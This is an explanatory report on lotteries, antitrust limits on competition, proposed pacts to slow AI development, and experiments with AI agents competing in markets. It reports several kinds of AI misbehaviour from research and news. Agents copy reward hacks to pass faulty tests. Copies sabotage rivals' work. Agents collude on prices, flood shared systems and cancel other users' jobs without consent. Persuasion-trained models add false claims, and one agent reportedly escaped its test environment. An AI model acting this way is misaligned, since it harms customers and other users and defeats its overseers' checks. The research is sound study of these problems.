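The Academy can now tell applicants who lose the draw that their proposals were good enough. Its chief executive says rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The draw also creates a natural experiment, since winners and losers differ only by chance. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly to study how the grants affect researchers' work.

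### Does the contest move to the threshold?

A high standard can use up all the time the draw saves. If the four researchers in the first example each had to work ten days to qualify, they would again spend 40 days between them and gain nothing. The organiser therefore does best with a standard that excludes weak applications but takes good applicants little time to meet.

The effect of a qualifying standard also depends on whether it is fixed or relative. If the top 45% qualify, applicants still compete for rank, though less fiercely, because they are competing for a chance at the prize instead of the prize itself. A fixed standard ends that rivalry, but any number of people may meet it, and each additional qualifier lowers everyone's odds in the lottery. An organiser who raised the standard to keep those odds from falling would start the escalation again.

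AI makes a written standard easier to meet. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* reports a proposal that funders give less weight to written applications and more to the research team and its past work. Scientists would then compete on their records. Gross and Bergstrom consider this less wasteful because the effort goes into research, but they warn that rewarding past success favours people who are already ahead.

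### Pooling exam ranks

A single draw is too crude for university admissions, where thousands of places differ in quality. In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025) study a more flexible version in which the exam authority gives everyone within a range of ranks the same score. Those students then draw lots for the places the group would have filled anyway.

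The best student in the range gets a worse place on average under a draw, so that student gains only if studying less is worth more than the difference. Suppose 100 students compete for 50 good places, each worth 10 to any student, and the same amount of study is four times as great a burden for a weak student as for a strong one. If 80 of the students are strong, they compete with each other until the burden of studying for a good place reaches 10, and nobody gains anything. With a draw and no studying, everyone would gain 5 on average. If only 20 are strong, they need to study only as much as a weak student would tolerate. That burden is 2.5 for them, so they gain 7.5 from the exam, more than the 5 they would expect from a draw. Pooling can therefore benefit everyone in a range where strong students are relatively common.

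Krishna and colleagues estimated how much students in Turkey value university places from their decisions to retake the entrance exam, and the cost of preparation from their choices of schools and private courses. They then simulated a policy that pools the lowest 63% of scores. Average welfare rose by 32%, and the pooled students gained 83% on average. Students above the range kept the same places and studied as much as before, so nobody lost. Unlike a grant lottery, this policy assigns places by lottery among the weaker candidates and still ranks the best.

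In a laboratory experiment with 602 participants, pooling raised total welfare by 18.9%, close to the 20% that the theory predicted. The theory also predicted no effect on participants with high ability, but they lost 1.7% because some who were just above the pooled range stopped paying for study materials and joined the draw. Each participant faced fixed admission thresholds instead of live rivals, so the experiment tested how people respond to the incentives but not how they compete with each other.

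The model assumes that all students rank universities in the same order and that preparing for the exam has no net value apart from a better score. In the simulation, the pooled students stop preparing altogether. If preparing would have taught them something useful, the 32% figure does not include that loss. The gain is also an average over the possible results of the draw, and some students will end up with worse places than their exact rank would have given them.

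### Do lotteries ignore merit?

A lottery can reject an outstanding candidate and accept an adequate one. For decades, Dutch medical schools chose among qualified applicants by a lottery that gave better odds to those with higher school grades. In the 1990s, an applicant with an average of 9.6 out of 10 repeatedly lost the draw. After a public outcry, the government guaranteed places to applicants with an average of at least 8.

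The Netherlands abolished the lottery in 2017 and had universities select students themselves. Companies sold preparation courses for the selection tests, and critics argued that selection favoured applicants from better-off families. Since 2023 universities have been free to use lotteries again.

The objection is strongest where judges can easily and reliably tell an outstanding candidate from a good one. Judges often cannot do this in grant competitions, so a ranking of the best proposals already depends partly on luck. Gross and Bergstrom add that applicants who do not realise this put too much work into their proposals.

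### Multiple entries in the H-1B visa lottery

A draw gives people a reason to enter more than once. This quickly became a problem with the American H-1B visa, which lets employers hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs. The government can grant up to 85,000 new visas a year under the cap, and it holds a draw when demand is higher. In 2020 it began letting employers register candidates online, at first for $10 each, before preparing a full petition.

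Until 2024 the government entered every registration in the draw, as NAFSA's *USCIS Rule Improving H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program* explains. If a quarter of registrations win, a candidate with one registration has a 25% chance, and a candidate with registrations from four employers has a 68% chance. WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2025 H-1B Registration Statistics* reproduces the official figures:

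| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | Registrations for people entered more than once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 |
| 2025, one chance per person | 470,342 | 47,314 |

In the H-1B visa lottery for 2024, about 96,000 people had an average of more than four registrations each. Some had several genuine job offers, but USCIS, the immigration agency, suspected that companies were working together to improve their candidates' odds, and it referred cases for prosecution. Extra entries do not create extra visas, so each one reduced everyone else's chance, and candidates with a single employer lost the most.

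For the 2025 draw, the government identified candidates by their passports and gave each one chance, however many employers registered them. Registrations fell by 38%, but the number of people registered fell only from about 446,000 to 442,000 (USCIS, 2024), so nearly all of the drop came from fewer duplicates. This remedy depends on identities that are hard to copy. A draw among AI agents would lack them if one principal could enter many agents. The British Academy avoids the problem by accepting only one application per person in each round.

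In 2026 the government stopped giving every candidate the same chance. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B* (2025), a candidate gets between one and four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with local pay for the same occupation. An employer can improve a candidate's odds by raising the wage to the next level, as the department intended. The extra money goes to the worker, whereas money spent on duplicate registrations is wasted. Once the wage reaches the fourth level, raising it further brings no advantage.

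Registrations fell from about 344,000 to 212,000 in the first weighted draw, and the overall chance of success rose to nearly 40%, according to 虎嗅网's *美国H-1B新政* (2026), a Chinese news report. The share of winners with an American master's degree or higher rose from 57% to 71.5%. The weighting may not explain all of these changes, because in September 2025 the government had also imposed a $100,000 fee on employers who bring new H-1B workers from abroad. IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026) reports that litigation has temporarily blocked that fee. In August 2026 the government proposed another fee, of $103,265, for every petition under the cap. This fee might deter so many employers that the government would not need a draw.

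## How competition law treats agreements to limit a contest

Rivals who agree to compete less are usually breaking the law. Competition between firms lowers prices for customers and raises pay for workers, so governments treat an agreement to limit it as a cartel, even if the rivals sincerely think their contest is wasteful. A research funder that replaces a ranking with a lottery avoids this problem because it is only deciding how to give away its own money. Sports leagues have found ways to make some limits lawful, and AI companies that want to slow their own race are now looking for a lawful way to do so.

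### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the act as banning only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets or limiting output, are illegal per se, which means judges do not consider the reasons for them. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. They weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to it, and reject the agreement if a less restrictive one would have brought the same benefits.

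*Antitrust and Positional Arms Races* (Sabin, 2007) explains that per se rules spare courts long arguments about economics. The rules also condemn some agreements that a court would allow after a closer look. Few firms want to test which agreements are legal, because a private plaintiff who wins collects triple damages and the government can bring criminal charges.

### Good and bad reasons for a limit

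In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court upheld a rule on after-hours grain prices that was partly a limit on working hours. Members who traded grain still on its way to Chicago had to use the closing price of the afternoon session until the exchange reopened the next morning. The Board said it wanted to shorten its members' working day and weaken a few warehouse owners' control of night trading. Justice Louis Brandeis reasoned that every rule about trade restrains somebody, so a court must decide whether the rule merely regulates competition or suppresses it. The Board's rule affected a small part of the grain trade for part of the day, and it moved bargaining into the hours when most traders were present.

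In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on members competing on price for a job, which was part of its code of ethics. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider this argument because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. That is a serious obstacle to Frank's case for mutual limits, which starts from the harm that competition for rank does.

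The Court softened its position in 1999, in a case about a dental association's limits on advertising claims about price and quality. It held that the limits deserved a full analysis because they might have made the market work better, since patients find such claims hard to judge. Rivals may therefore argue that a rule improves competition, but not that they would all be better off with less competition.

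An agreement to limit competition between universities for students fell somewhere between these cases. MIT and the eight Ivy League universities had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to offer a student admitted to several of them roughly the same amount. A university's reputation depends on attracting the best students, so without the pact each had a reason to give its aid to the students with the highest grades rather than those with the lowest incomes. The government sued in 1991. MIT lost at trial, but in *United States v. Brown University* (1993) an appeals court ordered the trial court to hear the case again and consider the benefits to poorer students more seriously. The government then settled on terms that allowed most of the arrangement.

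Congress also gave universities a limited exemption for agreements on need-based aid, but let it expire in 2022. That year former students sued a larger group of universities, alleging that some had favoured rich applicants and so had never qualified for the exemption. At least twelve have settled, for a total of about $320 million.

A limit is easier to defend when buyers and sellers agree to it than when direct competitors do. In the early 1980s, an association of racing drivers and track owners in New England made everyone use one brand of tyre for a year, because some drivers were gaining an edge by spending more on new designs. A tyre maker that was shut out of the races sued and lost on appeal in 1984. The court accepted that the rule saved money and made races depend more on driving skill. Sabin calls the rule a typical arms control agreement, but warns that the reasoning may apply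 only to sport.

### Limits that a union has accepted

Judges give leagues some leeway because a league cannot exist unless its members agree on rules. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court therefore applied the rule of reason to the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limits on how many football games colleges could televise. The NCAA still lost. It argued that the limits kept teams evenly matched, but the Court noted that they did not restrict what any college could spend on football.

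But a limit on spending can also be illegal. The NCAA later capped the pay of some junior coaches at $16,000 a year, partly to keep colleges from outspending each other. An appeals court struck down the cap in 1998, reasoning that cutting employers' costs does not in itself help competition. The NCAA paid the coaches $54.5 million.

A salary cap that clubs agreed only among themselves would be open to the same challenge. The caps in American football, basketball and hockey are lawful because the players' unions accepted them. Congress exempted unions from antitrust law in 1914 and strengthened the protection in 1932, and judges extended it to terms that employers negotiate with a union.

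Whether a limit on competition is legal can depend on whether it came from bargaining with a union. In Chicago, the butchers' union and the grocers agreed that shops would not sell fresh meat before 9 a.m. or after 6 p.m., and the Supreme Court upheld the agreement in 1965. Around Detroit, car dealers agreed among themselves to close on Saturdays and three evenings a week. They pointed to pressure from sales staff who wanted shorter hours, but they had not bargained with a union over the limit. The Federal Trade Commission ruled it illegal, and an appeals court largely agreed in 1992.

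The labour exemption can even cover terms that a union rejects. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court let the National Football League's clubs impose a salary of $1,000 a week on practice players after talks with the union deadlocked. Players who want to sue their league may therefore have to give up their union first. Football players did so in 1989 and won a jury verdict in 1992. The verdict helped them obtain free agency the following year in exchange for a salary cap.

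Baseball's locked-out players could do the same, because in 1998 Congress gave major-league players the right to bring antitrust suits over their employment. The Supreme Court had put baseball outside antitrust law in 1922, in a case brought by a Federal League club.

### Paying college athletes

College athletes have no union that could agree to a cap on their behalf. For decades the NCAA barred colleges from paying them and defended the ban with a passage in *Board of Regents* that praised amateur sport. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defense and upheld an order against limits on education-related benefits, such as computers and postgraduate scholarships. The athletes had not asked the Court to review the ban on other pay, so that ban remained.

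The *House v. NCAA* settlement, which a federal judge approved in June 2025, ended that ban. The NCAA and the biggest conferences agreed to pay about $2.8 billion over ten years, mostly to former athletes. Each college that joins the new system may also pay its current athletes directly, up to a yearly cap. The cap is 22% of what colleges in those conferences earn on average from media rights, tickets and certain other sources, and it began at about $20.5 million per college in 2025–26.

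Athletes may also earn money from sponsors, so a college's wealthy supporters could pay a player through a sham advertising deal. A clearing house checks that deals of $600 or more have a genuine business purpose and a fair price, as the FIA checks what Formula One teams pay their sister companies. No union agreed to the cap, so the labour exemption does not protect it from future lawsuits, and the NCAA has asked Congress for a separate exemption.

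### Sporting rules in Europe

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for those that bring efficiencies and pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers. The EU Court of Justice has added a second ground for allowing restrictions, which suits positional contests better. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for the steroid nandrolone argued that anti-doping rules unlawfully restricted their trade, and that the permitted level was so low that eating boar meat could put an athlete over it. The Court ruled that sporting rules must comply with competition law, but it accepted restrictions that are inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim, here fair sport, and go no further than necessary. The swimmers lost because they had not shown that the limit was excessive.

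The EU's Court of Justice limited the use of the *Meca-Medina* test in December 2023. Twelve leading football clubs had announced a breakaway Super League in 2021, and the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA had threatened to ban the clubs and their players. The Court ruled that a body which runs its own competitions may not require rival competitions to get its approval unless its criteria for approval are clear, fair and proportionate. It also held that the *Meca-Medina* test does not apply to rules whose object is to restrict competition. A governing body in Europe can therefore limit what contestants do more easily than it can stop them from leaving for a rival competition.

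### Should courts recognise wasteful races?

Sabin builds on Frank's work to ask whether American courts should treat the waste in a race as a reason to let competitors limit it. He gives the example of a professional association that caps each member's yearly spending on advertising. If the advertisements mostly cancel out, the members keep their positions and spend the money on something more useful, and they might also compete harder on price and quality. Sabin thinks a court would probably apply the rule of reason to such a cap and might uphold it.

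Any cartel could claim to be ending a wasteful race. Suppose two firms each spend $30 million a year on advertisements that only cancel each other out. If they agree to stop, they save a total of $60 million a year and customers lose nothing. If they instead agree to charge $1 more on 60 million sales a year, and sales don't fall, they also gain $60 million, but customers pay all of it. The firms could describe either agreement as an end to ruinous competition. To tell the two apart, a court has to work out whether customers benefited from the advertising, which is especially hard when advertisements also tell people about lower prices.

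One safeguard would be to accept the argument only from bodies with no direct financial interest in the limit, such as universities sharing out student aid. But Sabin concedes that rivals nearly always save money when a race stops. Courts are also poorly placed to supervise a limit, because they rule after the fact, when the market may have changed. He therefore prefers that regulators deal with most such races. Where the law permits advance approval, he suggests an exemption that expires after a set period, so that officials can watch how the rivals use it.

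### The AI companies' proposals

AI companies describe their own contest in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the companies' leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might become necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

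*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's leaders published on 30 November, proposes agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. OpenAI argues that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

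OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and calculate

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. Better prediction lowers both. Publishing the scores shows competitors how far a company has got. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, decided to accept this disadvantage. Governments with secrets to protect face the same problem with arms inspectors.

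Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. A company can also easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks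 is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar substitution after they capped missile launchers but not warheads in 1972, by adding warheads.

Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves, but companies would have to agree on how to test each one.

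### Would an agreement be legal?

A joint pause is an agreement between competitors not to develop and release products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to overcome *Professional Engineers*, in which the Court rejected public safety as a defence. A court might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the companies' business, but Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out whether it would be.

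The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. The risk is lowest if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is then no agreement to prosecute. It is higher if the companies sign separate contracts with a common auditor, because one company's failed test could still stop another's work, and highest if they sign a pact with one another. Verification and penalties help an arms treaty hold, but under competition law they would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

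OpenAI's proposal could count as either separate decisions or an agreement. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, companies would adopt the common limits individually, which sounds like separate decisions. But if companies publicly invite each other to adopt the same limit, a court may have reason to infer an agreement.

Four consumers made that argument before OpenAI published its proposal. On 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) mentions possible harm to paying subscribers. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that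 some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said his company would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under a per se rule they would not need to.

### Guidance, exemptions and a law

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, but American officials have shown little sympathy. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out rivals (Law360,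 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some critics of big technology companies agree, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

A bipartisan Senate bill from July 2026 would give AI companies that share information about threats an exemption from competition law (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption would help them warn one another about a dangerous capability, but an agreement to slow development goes well beyond sharing information.

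Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many preferred guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead wants them to say when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four consumers in California.

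Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by setting the limit itself, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. The companies may also lobby together for such a law. American courts protect joint petitions to the government, even for a restraint that the petitioners could not lawfully agree on in private.

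## What AI agents do when they compete in markets

A lawful limit on AI companies' research would not cover contests among the agents their customers use. These agents can already shop, bid for work and haggle over prices, and researchers have begun to measure what happens when they trade with each other. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which AI models play every buyer and seller.

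### Answering first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, and others represent the businesses. A customer's agent searches, asks businesses about prices and services, receives offers and pays for one.

The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. With every model tested, the first offer won 60–100% of the time, and with most models the third almost never won. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of the least lopsided results, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13%. A contractor could more than quadruple its sales to such agents by answering first instead of third, without doing better work or charging less. Its rivals would then have to speed up too, as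 trading firms do.

Bansal and colleagues argue that speed would matter more than quality in such a market, but they report no test in which a later offer was better. An agent that chooses among equally good offers loses nothing by taking the first. Their indirect evidence is that when agents got a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents may have accepted poor offers that arrived before good ones, but the extra information may also have confused them.

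*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a related bias, towards the product listed first. Shopping agents choosing between two products took the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. For price-sensitive models, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a slightly cheaper rival could overcome it. For two models that mostly ignored price, it was worth more than 80%. If early offers work the same way, businesses would have much less reason to race to be first when agents are price-sensitive. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's other preferences only if the model first overcomes the first-offer effect. No repeat of the Microsoft experiment with 2026 models appears to have been published.

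### Winning customers with false claims

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, a model wrote competing pitches for a product, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers who commented on them and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. Two other versions used election candidates and news stories. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

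El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained original on new material, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. These are the results for the training method that also used the audience's comments:

| Contest and model | Trained model's win rate | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
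| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. But false claims and success did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate and sold hardly any better, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate and more popular. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to human taste.

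El and Zou's experiment shows the incentive to start a race, but they did not test what happens when a rival trains its model too.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Once a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat also cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents still cheated if the record showed that the cheat had passed, compared with 20% if the record included no verdict.

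Vaid's 17 experiments used six commercial models, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. The agents were teammates, so the results may not carry over to rivals. But sellers in a market can also see which tactics succeed, and they risk losing customers to competitors who use those tactics.

### Better models and better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each volunteer's agent had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting the volunteer. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers exchanged the goods. All the agents in this market used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model.

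Anthropic also ran parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

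These differences only move money between buyer and seller. Anthropic estimates that if both sides of a deal switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would change by 23 cents, and each side would pay for the bigger model. The volunteers didn't notice a disadvantage and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. People who can't tell that their agent is losing have little reason to upgrade, but a company that compares thousands of deals probably could.

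A more capable model does not always win. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which eight models and two simple fixed strategies competed for work over 100 rounds. In each round an agent could bid for jobs or train to improve its skills, and the platform chose among bids by reputation and price. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B won 15.0% of the market, slightly more than GPT-5's 14.2%. GPT-OSS-120B's winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, while GPT-5's averaged 74%.

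Unlike a human freelancer, an AI agent with enough computing power can do many jobs at once. Using agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues found that this ability let those with the best reputations take much more of the work. Inequality was far lower when the market had many kinds of job, each with its own reputation score.

Purpose-built programs can also beat general-purpose language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) reports a tournament in which shippers and carriers bargained over freight prices before a matching rule paired them. None of the nine specialised programs led in every condition. One beat all its rivals when carriers were scarce, but found a partner only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce. Nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two best programs and won none. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a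 partner in only 2.5% of negotiations because its answers often exceeded the 90-second limit on the researchers' single graphics processor. The largest language model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the tournament is only weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### Undercutting and flooding

Chiu and colleagues also varied what bidders could see. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut them, and winning bids fell to 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. In the main experiment, agents also trained less with prices revealed. Clients therefore paid less at first but later had to choose among less-skilled agents.

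Some undercutting produces many messages and little change in price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), more than 90% of the time when sellers beat the best offer, they did so by a single cent. If two sellers start at $12 and would both go as low as $10, they need 200 such cuts to reach $10. An auction that collected their lowest prices could reach the same price with two messages.

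Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that produced a much larger flood. Agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second, although the requests added no capacity. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, which is more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

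Agents can also stop competing too early. In the same report, three to eight agents with identical costs set prices in a simulated market. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and when they didn't, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. Like a cartel, this avoids a price war at the customers' expense.

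Newer models may handle conflict better. Anthropic told each of three copies of a model to rewrite the same software in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. All the models it tested sabotaged their rivals' work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended, but with the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

### One agent each or one for everyone

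*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether groups do worse when each user has a separate agent. The study ran 77 scenarios with up to five models from 2026. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers shared a queue for software changes, and urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic. The separate agents could message one another. The paper scores the first two settings as a share of the best possible outcome, and the clinic setting by how often the clinic saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who made way.

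| Setting and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software queue, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic with scattered information, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic with scattered information, Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

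Much of this loss came from poor coordination rather than escalation. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some agents were aggressive. The GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. But runs with such interference usually scored higher, perhaps because it freed the budget for more valuable work.

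Clearer instructions removed the clinic's loss. When the instructions required the agents to book urgent patients for the same day and act on information from relatives, Opus 5 succeeded in 95% of cases across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions. Rival companies would find such rules easier to accept than a shared agent, which could amount to a cartel if it set their prices.

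### Gains that do not cancel out

Agents can also create value by finding better matches between buyers and sellers. In the Microsoft market, most of the commercial models got better results for customers than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but ignored other requirements, such as parking. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. A restaurant that loses the order is worse off, but the customer gets a meal that fits the request.

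In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents with different skills hired one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The trade produced gains even after subtracting computing costs, but settling payments remained a problem. The buyer had to pay only half the agreed price and could decide whether the work deserved the rest.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies agents that bid for the right to answer a user's question and earn more for a better answer. In the worst case, a simple auction could lose about 37% of the possible value by choosing the wrong agents, but losses in simulations were often much smaller.

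A price cut mostly moves money from seller to buyer, and it creates new value only if it leads to more trade or gives the work to someone who can do it at lower cost. Contests over quality can create more value. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to the quality of the work instead of paying a flat fee, their measure of clients' benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66.

### From simulations to live markets

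Simulations leave out much of what restrains or worsens a real contest. In the Microsoft market, neither side learned from earlier deals, so a business could not lose customers by disappointing them. Chiu and colleagues left out the cost of computing, which might discourage an agent from bidding endlessly. Copies of the same model also tend to act alike, which may exaggerate flooding and collusion compared with a market of many different agents.

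Project Deal involved real goods, but its traders were colleagues who had volunteered for a week, not companies that depended on winning. Chiu and colleagues cite several online marketplaces for AI freelancers, such as ClawGig. Records from these marketplaces could show whether agents undercut one another or race to answer first. For now, the strongest real-world evidence of a race between automated traders comes from stock exchanges.

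### What agents compete on

The experiments suggest that five resources can put an agent ahead of its rivals. The last column is inferred from how each advantage works, because few of the experiments let every agent escalate.

| Resource | How an agent gets ahead | If every agent does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | It answers before its rivals | Nobody stays ahead, and businesses have paid for faster systems |
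| Computing power | It thinks more within the time limit or takes on more jobs | Costs rise, though some of the work may improve |
| Number of messages or entries | It claims more places in a queue or draw | Each message or entry is worth less, and the system may clog |
| Model quality | It bargains better and finds better matches | Bargaining advantages largely cancel, but better matches remain |
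| Honesty | It gives up some honesty to win customers | Nobody gains an advantage, and customers get worse information |

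## Platform operators as rule-setters for AI agents

The platform operator, the single company that runs a marketplace, often has the power to limit these contests. It sets the rules for agents, decides who can enter, sees every message and can expel anyone who breaks the rules. A sports league has similar powers, but it needs its clubs' agreement to impose a cap and then has to look for payments outside the registered contracts. A marketplace, by contrast, can build a limit into its software, so that a message over the limit has no effect.

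The operator's interests may conflict with this role. Many marketplaces earn commissions or sell advertising, so they can profit from activity that leaves traders no better off, as stock exchanges do when they sell faster access. An operator may also run an agent that competes with the ones it regulates. If its rules are too strict, buyers and sellers may leave for another marketplace, whereas a baseball player has no comparable league to join.

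### How an auction's ending changes the bidding

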